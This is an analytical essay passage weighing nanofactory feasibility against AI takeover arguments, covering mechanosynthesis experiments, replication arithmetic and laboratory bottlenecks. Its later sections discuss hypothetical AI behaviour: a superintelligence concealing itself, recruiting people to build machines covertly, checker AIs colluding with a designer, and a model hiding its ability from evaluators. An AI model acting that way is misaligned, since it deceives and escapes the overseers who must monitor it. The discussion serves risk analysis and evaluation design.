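Freitas and Merkle's list of unsolved problems is the most detailed published account of the work needed to get from placing a few carbon atoms to building a nanofactory, though they call it "lengthy but almost certainly incomplete." The Nanofactory Collaboration version divides the work into four stages, which are the basic reactions, assembling parts, running many tools in parallel, and designing the machines. It lists seven laboratory demonstrations for the first stage. Experimenters have carried out the first four, though on silicon rather than the diamond Freitas and Merkle prefer. They have removed a hydrogen atom by force alone, put one back, placed a pair of carbon atoms, and carried out several reactions at the same site. The other three are to make a new diamond-like structure with a repeatable sequence of reactions, to build a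 sizable three-dimensional structure, and to build a curved one with strained bonds. Nobody has yet made a machine part by mechanosynthesis, so work on the later stages has hardly begun.

| What is missing | What calculation could shorten | What needs trials |
|---|---|---|
| More reactions | Proposing tools and ruling out those with unfavorable energies | Measuring how often each reaction works beside finished structures |
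| Reloadable tools | Designing the reloading steps | Showing that a tool still works after many cycles |
| Three-dimensional parts | Choosing the order in which to place atoms | Building a second layer and detaching the finished part |
| Error correction | Listing likely mistakes and a repair for each | Finding the mistakes nobody predicted |
| Parallel operation | Designing the arrays and their controls | Running many tools without inspecting every step |
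| Power and material supply | Designing motors, pumps and cooling | Measuring friction, heat and leaks in real parts |

Calculation helps most when one outcome is much more favorable than the others. It was little help with CBN's germanium tool. Cowie and colleagues put the energy difference between the carbon's bonds to germanium and to silicon at 0.061 electronvolts, but a month later Blue and colleagues put it at 0.029. The two estimates differ by about as much as the quantity being estimated, so only trials could show which bond usually breaks.

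Blue and colleagues also found that the outcome depended on how the atoms moved during the reaction. In their experiments, the microscope brought the two surfaces straight together and pulled them straight apart. Sliding or tilting one of them might favor a different product. A simulation could suggest which movements to try, but researchers would still have to test them experimentally.

A finished part would also have to come off the surface it grew on. Freitas and Merkle suggest building parts on piers, or on a layer that dissolves afterward. A gripper would then have to pick up each part without sticking to it permanently.

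### Why one tool is not enough

A cube of diamond one micrometer on a side, about the volume of a bacterium, contains roughly 1.8 × 10¹¹ atoms. A tool that placed one pair of carbon atoms every second, without stopping or making a mistake, would need about 2,800 years to build it.

Present instruments are slower than that. According to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), an AI-guided microscope at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center, takes about a minute to move a molecule once. At one pair a minute, building the cube would take 167,000 years.

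The manipulator arm in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms. A single tool placing atoms in pairs could place that many in 23 days at one pair a second, or in just under four years at one pair a minute. A slow microscope might therefore build a first small machine, if all the necessary reactions were available, but it could not make anything in quantity.

Other methods of moving atoms are much faster. MIT (2026) announced a technique, developed with Oak Ridge and other institutions, that moves tens of thousands of atoms within a material in minutes at room temperature. At 10,000 atoms a minute, moving as many atoms as the cube contains would still take more than 30 years. The technique also only rearranges atoms inside an existing material, whereas a nanofactory has to add new ones.

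The only way to shorten these times is to use many tools at once. A million tools, each placing a pair every second, would finish the cube in about a day. But single-use tools like CBN's would not work for a much larger product. In the microscope that Barrera and colleagues built, each tool molecule produces an image up to 100 nanometers across, and the molecules must be far enough apart that their images do not overlap. At that spacing, the molecules needed for a kilogram of diamond would cover about 250,000 square kilometers of silicon, roughly the area of the United Kingdom.

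People also couldn't inspect a million placements a second by eye. Freitas and Merkle expect experimenters to check every step at first, then drop most of the checks as they learn how the reactions behave. They think reducing the checks is probably essential for running large numbers of tools.

They also compare the 5 × 10²⁵ placements in a kilogram of diamond with the roughly 10²⁴ transistor operations a desktop computer performs without error in a day. The comparison shows that people already run processes with an enormous number of steps. But a digital circuit restores its signal to a clean 0 or 1 at each stage, which removes small errors before they build up, whereas a misplaced atom stays until something removes it.

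Proving that a reaction is reliable enough takes many trials. If it never fails in *n* attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. Showing directly that errors are as rare as the *Nanosystems* arm requires, about one in 2.9 million placements, would take almost nine million attempts without an error. At a minute per attempt, that would take 17 years with one microscope, or two months with a hundred. Researchers could save time by provoking failures at a higher temperature and extrapolating, or by building the arm and seeing whether it works.

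### The arithmetic of self-copying

Engineers might be able to make a million positioning devices with the methods they use for computer chips. Making kilograms of product in a few hours would take trillions of them, so the devices would probably have to make more devices. If every device makes one working copy of itself in each round, one device becomes 2ⁿ devices after *n* rounds. That is about a thousand devices after 10 rounds, a million after 20 and 70 trillion after 46.

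The length of a round depends on how long a device takes to place as many atoms as it contains. Suppose, for illustration, that a complete device has a billion atoms. At two atoms a second, it would take 16 years to copy itself, and 46 rounds would take more than 700 years. At a million atoms a second, the rate Drexler assumed in *Nanosystems*, a copy would take 17 minutes and all 46 rounds about 13 hours.

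Self-copying therefore brings explosive growth only after someone has made the tools fast. The growth also depends on how many of the copies work. If only 60 percent did, the number of working devices would grow by a factor of 1.6 each round, and reaching fifty trillion would take 68 rounds instead of 46.

### Could an AI skip the trials?

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would need very few experiments. In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, he argued that people use only a small part of the information in what they observe. He imagined a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple, and wrote that by the third frame it would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis.

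Information theory gives this argument some support. A yes-or-no result can at best halve the number of remaining possibilities, but 40 perfectly chosen experiments could still pick out one hypothesis among a trillion. Human researchers are far less efficient than this, partly because they often cannot work out what each hypothesis predicts.

The reply by titotal also begins there. DFT is only an approximation, and more accurate methods quickly come to need too much computing time as the number of atoms grows. A single high-quality calculation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Experiments then run into problems that the calculation didn't include, such as the imaging problem that ended the attempt on diamond, or a colleague contaminating the samples. People also have to order parts, prepare samples and repair instruments. Robots could take over much of this, but someone would first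 have to build the robotic laboratory using ordinary technology.

Weeks of computing would not stop a patient AI, and a superintelligence might find much better approximations than DFT. The surprises are a more serious obstacle. A clever enough observer might guess general relativity from little evidence because the theory is compact. But no compact theory predicts where the defects are on a particular silicon chip, so finding them requires inspecting the chip.

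The best evidence on Yudkowsky's side is that a designer can avoid reactions whose outcomes are too hard to predict. Drexler did this in *Nanosystems*, and so did Blue and colleagues when they redesigned their tool to remove silicon. A better designer might find many predictable reactions with little trial and error. But Blue and colleagues already knew from experiments that the germanium tool often pulled silicon out of the surface, so they were not working from theory alone.

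Titotal and Yudkowsky also had different systems in mind. Titotal's argument covered roughly the next decade and assumed that AI would not rapidly improve itself. The argument is strong for AI that resembles a good research team, but weaker for the far more capable system Yudkowsky described.

### The limit on speeding up

Even a very fast thinker has to wait for work that cannot go any faster. Suppose this work takes up a fraction *f* of a project's time, and AI makes everything else *s* times faster. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

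1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, this can never exceed 1/*f*. Computer engineers call the rule Amdahl's law.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a project would take people 20 years, with 12 years of design, calculation and programming followed by eight years of laboratory work. An AI that did the first 12 years' work a thousand times faster would still need just over eight years for the whole project, making it about 2.5 times faster. If the AI also chose its experiments well enough to need only a quarter as many, the laboratory work would take two years and the whole project would be about ten times faster. In this example, reducing the number of experiments saves far more time than any further gain in thinking speed could, which is why the dispute over inference is important.

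Adding laboratories helps when experiments do not depend on one another, but some do. For example, nobody can test a second layer of carbon until the first layer works. In a hypothetical case, 200 consecutive rounds of building and testing would take nearly eight years at two weeks each, but less than seven months at one day each. Nobody knows how many such rounds a nanofactory would take.

### What AI has done so far

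Protein folding is the best-known case of prediction replacing experiment. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict how a protein folds. Yudkowsky remarked in 2022 that this objection had become less common after AlphaFold 2, a system from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of a great many proteins. He was right that the critics had underestimated AI. But DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 known structures, which experimenters had been collecting in a public archive since 1971. The system did not work out the shapes from physics and a handful of observations. Protein designers rely on the same archive, and they still make their candidates in the laboratory to find out which work.

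Mechanosynthesis has no such archive. CBN's three main experimental papers report fewer than 800 attempts between them. Researchers could generate far more training data with DFT, but an AI trained on those calculations would learn their errors too. Better protein design should help with the first stage of Drexler's route, in which protein machines work in water, but would help much less with the dry machinery that comes later.

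AI has become much better at calculation since titotal wrote in 2023. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3. In several cases Chandra and colleagues first marked its answer wrong, then found the mistake in the expert's solution. GPT-6 Astra solved all four problems on electronic structure, the field that includes DFT.

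Experts had chosen these problems, and known methods were enough to solve them. The only problem that no agent solved was to find the equation behind a given curve. Working backward from data to a law is close to what Yudkowsky expects of a superintelligence, but one problem with slightly tricky wording is weak evidence either way. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) used 82 harder, unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, and GPT-6 Astra solved 14.0 percent of them on average. That is impressive for open problems, but far below its score on routine research calculations.

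AI agents can also run simulations. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes a group of agents that carries out a complex simulation method from start to finish. Most of the design work in the table above could soon go much faster, if it has not already started to.

Progress in the laboratory has been slower. Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, used the Oak Ridge microscope to slide carbon monoxide molecules across copper at 9.7 kelvins. One AI model finds the molecules in each image. Another chooses the voltage, current and speed for each push, and learns from a reward that grows as the molecule gets closer to its target. The system arranged 37 molecules in a pattern that makes electrons at the copper surface behave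 like those in graphene. This took about 900 moves over 25 hours, or about 24 per molecule.

Judging by the paper, the process was semi-automated. Sometimes the tip changed shape and molecules began to move in the wrong direction, and a person had to restore the tip before the AI could continue. When the team fitted a new tip, they had to collect more data and retrain the model. The press release that AZoNano carried also calls the process semi-automated, but earlier it describes the system as fully automated and says it ran for more than 25 hours "without a human operator."

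The microscope's distance scale was also wrong by 11 percent, enough to put a molecule a nanometer off target over ten nanometers. Narasimha and colleagues measured the error by arranging a few molecules by hand, then redesigned the pattern and restarted the automated construction. This is the kind of laboratory surprise titotal had in mind, but a simple check was enough to deal with it.

Sliding ready-made molecules over copper is much easier than mechanosynthesis. For one small test pattern, the team accepted errors of up to 0.3 nanometers, about twice the length of a carbon–carbon bond in diamond. But CBN's method largely avoids the changing metal tip that caused most of the trouble at Oak Ridge, and Blue and colleagues suggest that machine learning could help classify its images. An AI that ran CBN's microscope at one attempt a minute could make 1,440 attempts a day, nearly twice as many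 as the company's three main papers report.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory is also developing automated laboratories that compare simulations with experiments and use the discrepancies to form new hypotheses. Its researchers are automating the work one task at a time. A laboratory like this could greatly reduce wasted trials, but its progress would still be limited by how fast its instruments produce results.

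## What the AI risk argument needs from nanotechnology

The need for slow laboratory work is reassuring only if an AI could not do serious harm without nanotechnology. Yudkowsky made nanotechnology a standard example among people who worry about AI, but he does not think his argument depends on it. Some of his critics think part of his argument does.

### The scenario and its versions

By about 2013, Yudkowsky was describing a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, that looks for the fastest way to gain power over the physical world. It works out how proteins fold and orders custom proteins from laboratories. When mixed, these form an artificial ribosome. It builds a second generation of machines, which build a third, which build molecular nanotechnology.

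Yudkowsky's best-known version comes from a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. In this version, the AI hides that it is an AI and pays or persuades someone to mix the proteins. The final products are solar-powered "diamondoid bacteria" that build copies of themselves from elements in the air, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky gives no design, schedule or list of reactions.

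Nanotechnology plays a smaller part in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he published in 2025 with Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to *Resources for Chapter 6*, an online supplement, the book answers the objections that such technology is impossible science fiction and that even a superintelligence would take a long time to gain a decisive advantage. But the book's takeover story does not assume that the AI can do general-purpose atomically precise manufacturing.

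Yudkowsky and Soares make the technical case in another supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could develop Drexler's technology, because they think the design could mostly be worked out by thinking and do not expect testing to take very long. They add that this guess "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book."

### Four premises

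As an argument, the scenario needs four premises, each of which assumes the ones before it.

1. *The technology is possible.* Physics has to allow it, and a whole manufacturing system has to work.
2. *An AI could design it.* The AI has to know which reactions and parts will work, mostly without trying them.
3. *The AI could get it built unnoticed.* None of the four levels of feasibility covers this premise, which is about people and institutions as much as chemistry.
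4. *The AI could finish before anyone stopped it.* This is the fourth level, development within a given time.

If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true would be 41 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be 6 percent.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their case for the first premise with algae, which are microscopic, solar-powered factories that copy themselves in less than a day. They argue that engineers could do better than evolution, which can only reach a design through small changes that are each useful at the time. An arm for placing atoms is useless until it is complete, so evolution would be unlikely to produce one even if one were easy to build. This is a good explanation of why nature contains no nanofactories, but Jones offered another, that soft machines suit the conditions inside cells better than rigid ones. The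 absence of natural nanofactories therefore doesn't show whether they are possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that proteins mostly hold their folded shapes through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. In the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, Yudkowsky wrote that he now mostly says "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" makes people worry that nobody knows how to build diamond mechanically. Titotal replied that ordinary bacteria are already full of covalent bonds, and that weak forces can also be an advantage because a machine that assembles things has to let go of them. "Covalently bonded" covers more materials than "diamondoid", which makes the first premise more likely to be true but the second harder to check, because the most detailed published calculations are about diamond.

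The 2026 experiments support the first premise only for single reactions. They give mixed evidence on the second, because calculations predicted one tool's behavior well but another's poorly.

Titotal's main objection to the third premise is that a covert AI would have to work at the speed of human laboratory staff or get people to build it an automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo replied that he was not assuming secrecy. He imagined a million cooperating superintelligences with an obedient nation of human servants, who would do the physical work and could build an automated laboratory in a year or two.

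This avoids the third premise by making a much larger assumption, that AIs already command a nation. Such AIs would have much of the power that nanotechnology was supposed to give them. Titotal asked whether anyone in that nation would warn the rest of the world, and Kokotajlo put off answering.

Kokotajlo guessed there was about a 50 percent chance of some very powerful nanofactory-like technology in his scenario, but only a 5 percent chance that it would use diamondoid materials. He also wrote that if development took ten years or more, the AIs would probably have better ways to take over. The fourth premise therefore requires development within a few years, even if nobody is trying to stop the AI.

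Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow a superintelligence down, but in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* they expect it to find ways around much of the delay. Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule. That 13 percent reduction is weak evidence that better thinking could compress decades of laboratory work into months.

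### Free-roaming replicators and enclosed factories

The 2022 scenario needs machines that copy themselves outdoors. Manufacturing does not need such machines, as Drexler and Phoenix argued in "Safe exponential manufacturing" (2004). In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler summarized their message, which was that systems that do not replicate themselves are simpler and more efficient. He complained that talk of runaway machines had distracted people from serious questions about research and strategic competition.

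A factory would be simpler because it can get purified materials, power and instructions from outside. A free-roaming replicator has to find raw materials, collect energy, carry its own instructions and keep water and oxygen away from its reactive tools.

Drexler told GiveWell that grey goo could not happen by accident, because someone would have to design it. He and Phoenix thought such replicators were physically possible, and Phoenix expected that someone would eventually try to make them. Both considered other dangers more likely and more urgent. GiveWell's examples of these dangers were new kinds of drones and easily made centrifuges for enriching uranium.

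A hostile AI would be a deliberate designer, so the argument that accidents are unlikely does not apply to it. Drexler's point about simplicity still matters, because an AI in a hurry would have reason to choose the machine that is easier to build. An enclosed factory could make computers, robots and power equipment, and an AI with enough of these would no longer need people to keep it running. It would not matter much for this purpose if the factory worked only in a cold vacuum.

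The evidence for outdoor replicators made of diamond-like solids is much weaker. CBN's tools placed carbon in an ultrahigh vacuum at about 4 kelvins. Algae copy themselves outdoors, but they are soft and full of water. They also show that a short doubling time does not guarantee rapid spread. If one microscopic cell and all its descendants divided daily, together they would outweigh all other life in a little over three months. Algae don't grow like this because they run short of light and nutrients, and other organisms eat them. A diamond machine might be inedible, but it would still need light and materials.

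Yudkowsky and Soares cite a calculation by Freitas that tiny machines that run on sunlight and air could black out the sky and consume the biosphere in less than three days. Freitas thought nothing could do it faster. Yudkowsky and Soares say he relied on a mistaken assumption about radiation damage, and that the true limit might be anywhere from three hours to thirty days.

Sunlight sets a firmer limit on machines that take their carbon from the air. Turning carbon dioxide into diamond and oxygen requires at least 395 kilojoules per mole, and the atmosphere contains about 7.5 × 10¹⁶ moles of carbon dioxide. Converting all of it would take 3 × 10²² joules, more than all the sunlight that reaches the ground in three days. Machines that captured and used 1 percent of that sunlight would need almost a year. This limit rules out only the most extreme claims about speed, since killing people would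 take far less material.

Drexler also suggested to GiveWell that designers could limit nanofactories to a range of products that excludes weapons. That might stop an ordinary owner from misusing one, but it would be less useful against an AI that had designed the factory or could break into the software enforcing the limit.

### A lower bound on what?

Yudkowsky calls nanotechnology a "lower bound" on what a superintelligence could do. He means that people have already analyzed it in some detail, and a much better thinker should find something at least as powerful. But an analysis of what physics allows does not put a lower bound on what anyone can build by a given date.

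Feynman's 1959 talk, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite in their favor, shows the difference. Feynman estimated that 10¹⁵ bits, enough for all the books ever written, could fit into a cube about an eighth of a millimeter wide. He allowed 100 atoms per bit and knew this was enough because DNA uses only about 50. His estimate was therefore a real lower bound on what is physically possible.

After more than sixty years of enormous investment in miniaturization, engineers still have not reached the storage density of Feynman's cube, which everyone agreed was possible. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the storage element of a two-terabyte memory card is 0.6 millimeters wide and holds a fifty-seventh as many bits as the cube. Because it is also much larger than the cube, its density is about 6,000 times lower.

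Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a superintelligence could do the same work far faster, but that reply relies on the second and fourth premises. *Nanosystems* also provides a less secure bound than DNA does, because it describes machines that nobody has built. The best-supported bound comes from living things. An AI that could redesign microbes would already have a technology that is known to work, and several people who commented on titotal's essay thought it would choose that instead.

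Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a goal may be achievable even if a particular design for reaching it fails. Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that his exact design might fail, but think it would be a mistake to conclude that no artificial cell could work, since a thousand designs can fail as long as one succeeds. They apply similar reasoning to AI takeover as a whole.

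### When the favorite example weakens

Commenters on titotal's essay debated this reasoning using a story about a ship. Alice predicts the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows that they won't, she says it will hit a sandbar instead. The commenter who told the story thought Alice could still be right, but that her listeners should now trust her prediction somewhat less.

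Another commenter replied that the original prediction was of sabotage, and that exploding boilers were only one way a clever saboteur might do it. A third compared this to predicting that a much stronger chess player will win from a certain position. The person making the prediction may suggest losing moves, but the stronger player can choose better ones.

The chess comparison is helpful but too favorable to Yudkowsky. People trust a strong chess player because that player has won many games, but superintelligence has no such record. Some chess positions are also lost no matter who plays them.

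The critics also had a good answer. Almost anyone would become less confident if ten of the best examples failed, so a single failure should usually lower confidence a little. The size of the drop should depend on how many other routes there are and whether they rely on the same assumption. The table gives three hypothetical cases.

| Routes to takeover | Chance that at least one works | Chance after ruling out nanotechnology |
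|---|---|---|
| Twelve independent routes, each with a 32.5% chance | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| Nanotechnology at 60%, and two other independent routes at 10% each | 68% | 19% |
| Twelve routes that share an assumption | 73% | 60% |

The first case resembles the view in *For FAI* that nanotechnology is one of a dozen powerful options, so the argument loses little without it. In the second case, the argument depends mostly on nanotechnology, and the critics are right.

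In the third case, there is an even chance that a superintelligence can manage with very little experimentation. If it can, each route has a 60 percent chance of working, and if it can't, each has a 5 percent chance. Overall, each route has a 32.5 percent chance, the same as in the first case. But if nanotechnology fails, the chance that the shared assumption is true now falls from 50 to about 30 percent, which makes the other routes less likely to work too.

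The reason for a failure matters more to the AI risk argument than the failure itself. Moriarty's trouble with imaging diamond has no bearing on whether an AI could persuade people or break into computers. Proof that laboratory trials cannot be hurried would count against every plan that needs a new physical technology, including redesigned microbes, but not against plans that use money, persuasion or existing weapons. Likewise, the successful placement of carbon on silicon made nanotechnology slightly more plausible, but it did little to show that a superintelligence would win by some other means.

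Yudkowsky's supporters base their conclusion on general capability. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, written as a simpler alternative to Yudkowsky's 2022 list, starts from the fact that human brains can do astrophysics, though evolution never selected them for it. It argues that an AI with similar general ability in science would probably outperform people very soon after being built. This step doesn't depend on any particular invention, so a critic has to dispute the claim about general ability or argue that ability does not turn into power so easily.

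One commenter on titotal's essay identified a narrower claim that does depend on something like nanotechnology, which is that an AI takeover would come without warning. An AI that killed everyone would have to maintain its own computers, power stations and supply chains afterward. With ordinary technology, it would have to build robots and factories first, and people might notice. Easy nanotechnology would let it skip most of that preparation. Doubts about nanotechnology therefore weaken that claim, even if they barely affect the claim that an AI could eventually take over.

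### What an evaluator could test and watch

Evaluators normally test for a dangerous skill by setting tasks with known answers. Nobody has a working design for a nanofactory, so evaluators have nothing to compare an AI's design with. If an AI produced long, plausible plans for one, they would not know whether the plans worked without building the machine.

Yudkowsky compares the general problem to showing someone from the thirteenth century the plans for an air conditioner. Even with correct plans, that person would not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on laws of nature that nobody had discovered. Modern evaluators know the physics relevant to nanotechnology, but they would still struggle to find every function hidden in a design with millions of parts.

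They could test some of the necessary skills separately. For example, before a laboratory tried a new tool, an AI could predict how often the tool would release its carbon. CBN's unpublished results would make a good test because no model could have learned them from the public literature. An AI that accurately predicted the results for dozens of unfamiliar tools would have overcome one of the main obstacles to the second premise. A poor score would be less informative, because a model might hide its ability and a later one might do better.

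In a 2019 report on AI, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argued that highly capable AI could take the form of many services that each do a limited task, instead of one agent with long-term goals. One system could then design a machine while others checked it for faults. Yudkowsky doubts that this would work with very capable systems. In an example from his 2022 list, an AI that checks nanotechnology designs secretly agrees to approve a dangerous one in return for a share of what the system that designed it gains. People would have to understand the checkers well enough to know that they were not colluding with the designer.

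An evaluator who cannot judge a design can still look for signs that someone is building it. Direct work with scanning microscopes leaves clear records because it requires ultrahigh-vacuum chambers, cooling to a few kelvins and unusual custom-made molecules. But those records help only people who can interpret them. For example, titotal overlooked CBN even though Canada's government had announced support for it.

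The protein route in Yudkowsky's scenario would be harder to spot, because many laboratories order DNA and proteins, and a check for known hazards might not recognize parts of a machine nobody had built before. If each order independently had a 1 percent chance of making a supplier suspicious, ten orders would expose the AI about 10 percent of the time, and 200 orders about 87 percent of the time. The real risk might grow more slowly, because a disguise that worked once might work again. Still, the more experiments an AI needs, the less likely the third premise is to be true.

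GiveWell lists monitoring progress in the field as something a philanthropist could fund. AI companies can also monitor their own systems. Even staff who could not understand a molecular design could notice that a model had used a month of computing time on surface chemistry or bought unrequested proteins from a laboratory.

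## How to judge a technology that nobody has built

Readers of *Nanosystems* can check its calculations but cannot run the machines it describes. Anyone evaluating an AI's plans for a nanofactory would face the same difficulty. According to GiveWell, the National Research Council thought Drexler's questions fell outside both conventional science, which seeks new knowledge, and conventional engineering, which mostly designs things that people can build soon. Drexler has named this kind of work and explained why he thinks its results deserve belief.

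### Exploratory engineering

Drexler calls this work "exploratory engineering" or, in an appendix to *Nanosystems*, "theoretical applied science". An engineer designs a machine using only well-tested physics, leaves wide safety margins where the numbers are uncertain, and calculates whether it would work if someone made it, leaving aside how to make it. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), Drexler compares the method to conceptual design, the first phase of an ordinary engineering project. Exploratory engineering has a different purpose, which is to find a lower bound on what future technology could do.

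In *Theoretical Applied Science*, Szabo (1994) gives two examples of what the method excludes: wormholes, because the physics is too new, and dramatic improvements in long-range weather forecasting, because they would have needed a predictive theory that nobody had yet demonstrated.

Drexler's favorite precedent is spaceflight. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the necessary speeds, 41 years before one reached space, as Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) recounts. His equation is

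Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

where Δv is the speed the rocket gains, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its masses with and without fuel. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometers per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Hydrogen burned with oxygen produces exhaust at about 4.5 kilometers per second, so a single-stage rocket would have to weigh about eight times as much full as empty. With gunpowder, at roughly 1 kilometer per second, it would have to weigh about 12,000 times as much. The equation separates a promising fuel from a hopeless one before anyone builds either rocket.

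Epoch AI's other example is Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed communications satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before they existed. He was right about the orbit but wrongly imagined that the satellites would be space stations with crews.

These successes relied on a few quantities that people could measure or estimate well. *Nanosystems* relies on many more, including the behavior of surfaces, bearings and reactive tools that nobody had made. The rocket precedent shows that the method can work, but not that it works equally well for a machine with so many untested parts.

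In extracts from *Radical Abundance* published in Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering*, Drexler explains why he thinks scientists misjudge such proposals. At most one of several rival theories can be correct, but engineers with several workable designs can use any of them. Scientists look for the unknown, while engineers try to avoid it. A scientist may therefore see endless open questions in a project where an engineer already knows enough to proceed.

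### When safety margins fail

A margin protects a design against an error in the designer's numbers, but it may not help against an effect that the designer left out. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was more than strong enough to withstand the steady push of a high wind. In November 1940, four months after it opened, a wind of about 40 miles per hour set the deck twisting, and the motion grew until the bridge collapsed. The collapse exposed a flaw in that design, but it did not show that long suspension bridges were infeasible. Engineers built longer ones once they had learned to test for such motion.

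Szabo was therefore only partly right that new discoveries would not invalidate Drexler's designs. New laws of physics probably wouldn't, but known laws can have consequences that people haven't worked out. The designers of the 2003 germanium tool chose it using familiar bond strengths, but a fuller calculation from the same physics unexpectedly showed that the tool tended to take its carbon back.

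A twofold margin in stiffness can also be smaller than it looks. In the simple model of a vibrating tool described earlier, errors become more than 10,000 times as common if the stiffness is half the planned value. Designers therefore need margins in the final error rate as well as in the quantities that determine it.

Very small calculated error rates deserve particular suspicion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied the same problem in estimates of catastrophic risk. If X is the event and A means that the argument about it is sound, then

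P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of event X if argument A is sound. The argument can fail because its theory is inadequate, its model leaves something out or someone made an arithmetical mistake. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They regard this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws.

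Allis and Drexler calculated that their carbon-placing tool would fail to transfer its cargo about once in 10²⁴ operations. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the calculation has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the tool would fail once in 100 operations. The expected failure rate is then about one in 100,000, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. Further calculation with the same model would barely change this figure. An independent method would be a better check for the flaw, and an experiment would be the best one.

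Drexler has a reasonable answer to the general objection. He says a designer can choose systems that are simple enough to understand and avoid the rest. But the designer has to know which systems are simple enough, and sometimes people learn this only by testing them.

### Possible, practical and soon

Exploratory engineering does not predict when a technology will arrive. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson accepts that physics allows full nanotechnology and praises *Nanosystems* highly, but objects that Drexler gives no argument for expecting the technology to arrive suddenly. The same physics is consistent with steady progress over several centuries. Hanson guessed that people had come 10 to 30 percent of the way in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, leaving one to three centuries to go. His guess assumes a steady pace, and nobody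 knows how much work is needed in total. One commenter replied that machine intelligence could speed up progress.

Epoch AI proposes making such disagreements more precise by defining one technology, stating how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and then estimating how long those workers would need to develop it. Epoch AI could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's study of energy production. A similar analysis of nanotechnology would still need an estimate of how many experiments must be done one after another.

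A technology can also be possible but not worth building. A review of *Radical Abundance* on Fourmilab gives the example of a particle accelerator around the Earth's equator, which people could probably build given unlimited money and a few decades. In the comments on Soft Machines, Jones argued that engineers should compare molecular nanotechnology with whatever else will exist by the time it is ready.

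Nuclear-powered aircraft show why this comparison matters. The United States worked on them for about 15 years and spent around $1 billion. A bomber carried a working reactor into the air, though the reactor did not power it. By the time President Kennedy canceled the program in 1961, long-range missiles could do much of what the aircraft were meant to do.

### Why "impossible" and "feasible" need different evidence

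Refuting one design does not show that a technology is impossible. Suppose a hundred independent designs each have a 1 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 63 percent. If a critic refutes ninety of them, the chance that at least one of the other ten works is still almost 10 percent.

A good argument that a technology is impossible identifies something that every design must share. Conservation of energy rules out every machine that would produce energy from nothing, including machines nobody has thought of yet. Smalley's "fat fingers" argument also tried to identify such a feature, but it failed because a mechanosynthetic tool does not need a finger for every atom.

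Even a convincing argument that a technology is impossible leaves some doubt. Suppose the argument has a 90 percent chance of being sound, and the technology would have a 50 percent chance of working if the argument were wrong. The technology still has a 5 percent chance of working, by the formula that Ord and colleagues use.

A claim of feasibility has the opposite weakness, because every necessary step of at least one design has to work. If a design has five independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of working, the whole design has a chance of

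0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

or about 33 percent. One necessary step that cannot work reduces this to zero. A step that nobody has solved yet blocks the design only until someone solves it or finds a way around it.

Backup methods help a great deal if they are independent. If each of the five steps has two independent methods, each with an 80 percent chance of working, the chance that all five steps work rises to about 82 percent. But backups are often not independent. For example, two tools that place carbon differently may both be useless if nobody can image the surface.

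The calculation is also easy to abuse. A skeptic who divides the same project into 20 steps and gives each an 80 percent chance of success gets an overall chance of about 1 percent, though the project has not become any harder. Smaller steps should usually have higher probabilities, and success at one step may make the next more likely.

Cowie and colleagues, for example, divide each of the 2026 carbon placements into three events: the tool's carbon forms the intended bond, the bond to germanium breaks, and the carbon settles into position. The overall success rate was 93 percent, so if the three events were independent and equally reliable, each must have succeeded almost 98 percent of the time. If each had succeeded only 93 percent of the time, the overall rate would have been 80 percent.

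Garfinkel (1990), in *Critique of Nanotechnology*, complained that enthusiasts assumed other designs would work if the proposed ones failed. They were entitled to look for other designs. In the comments on Soft Machines, Chris Phoenix wrote that molecular manufacturing "isn't about one material." Allowing other materials makes the general idea harder to refute, but the calculations for diamond do not automatically apply to its replacement, so someone has to redo them.

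### How much a lack of results shows

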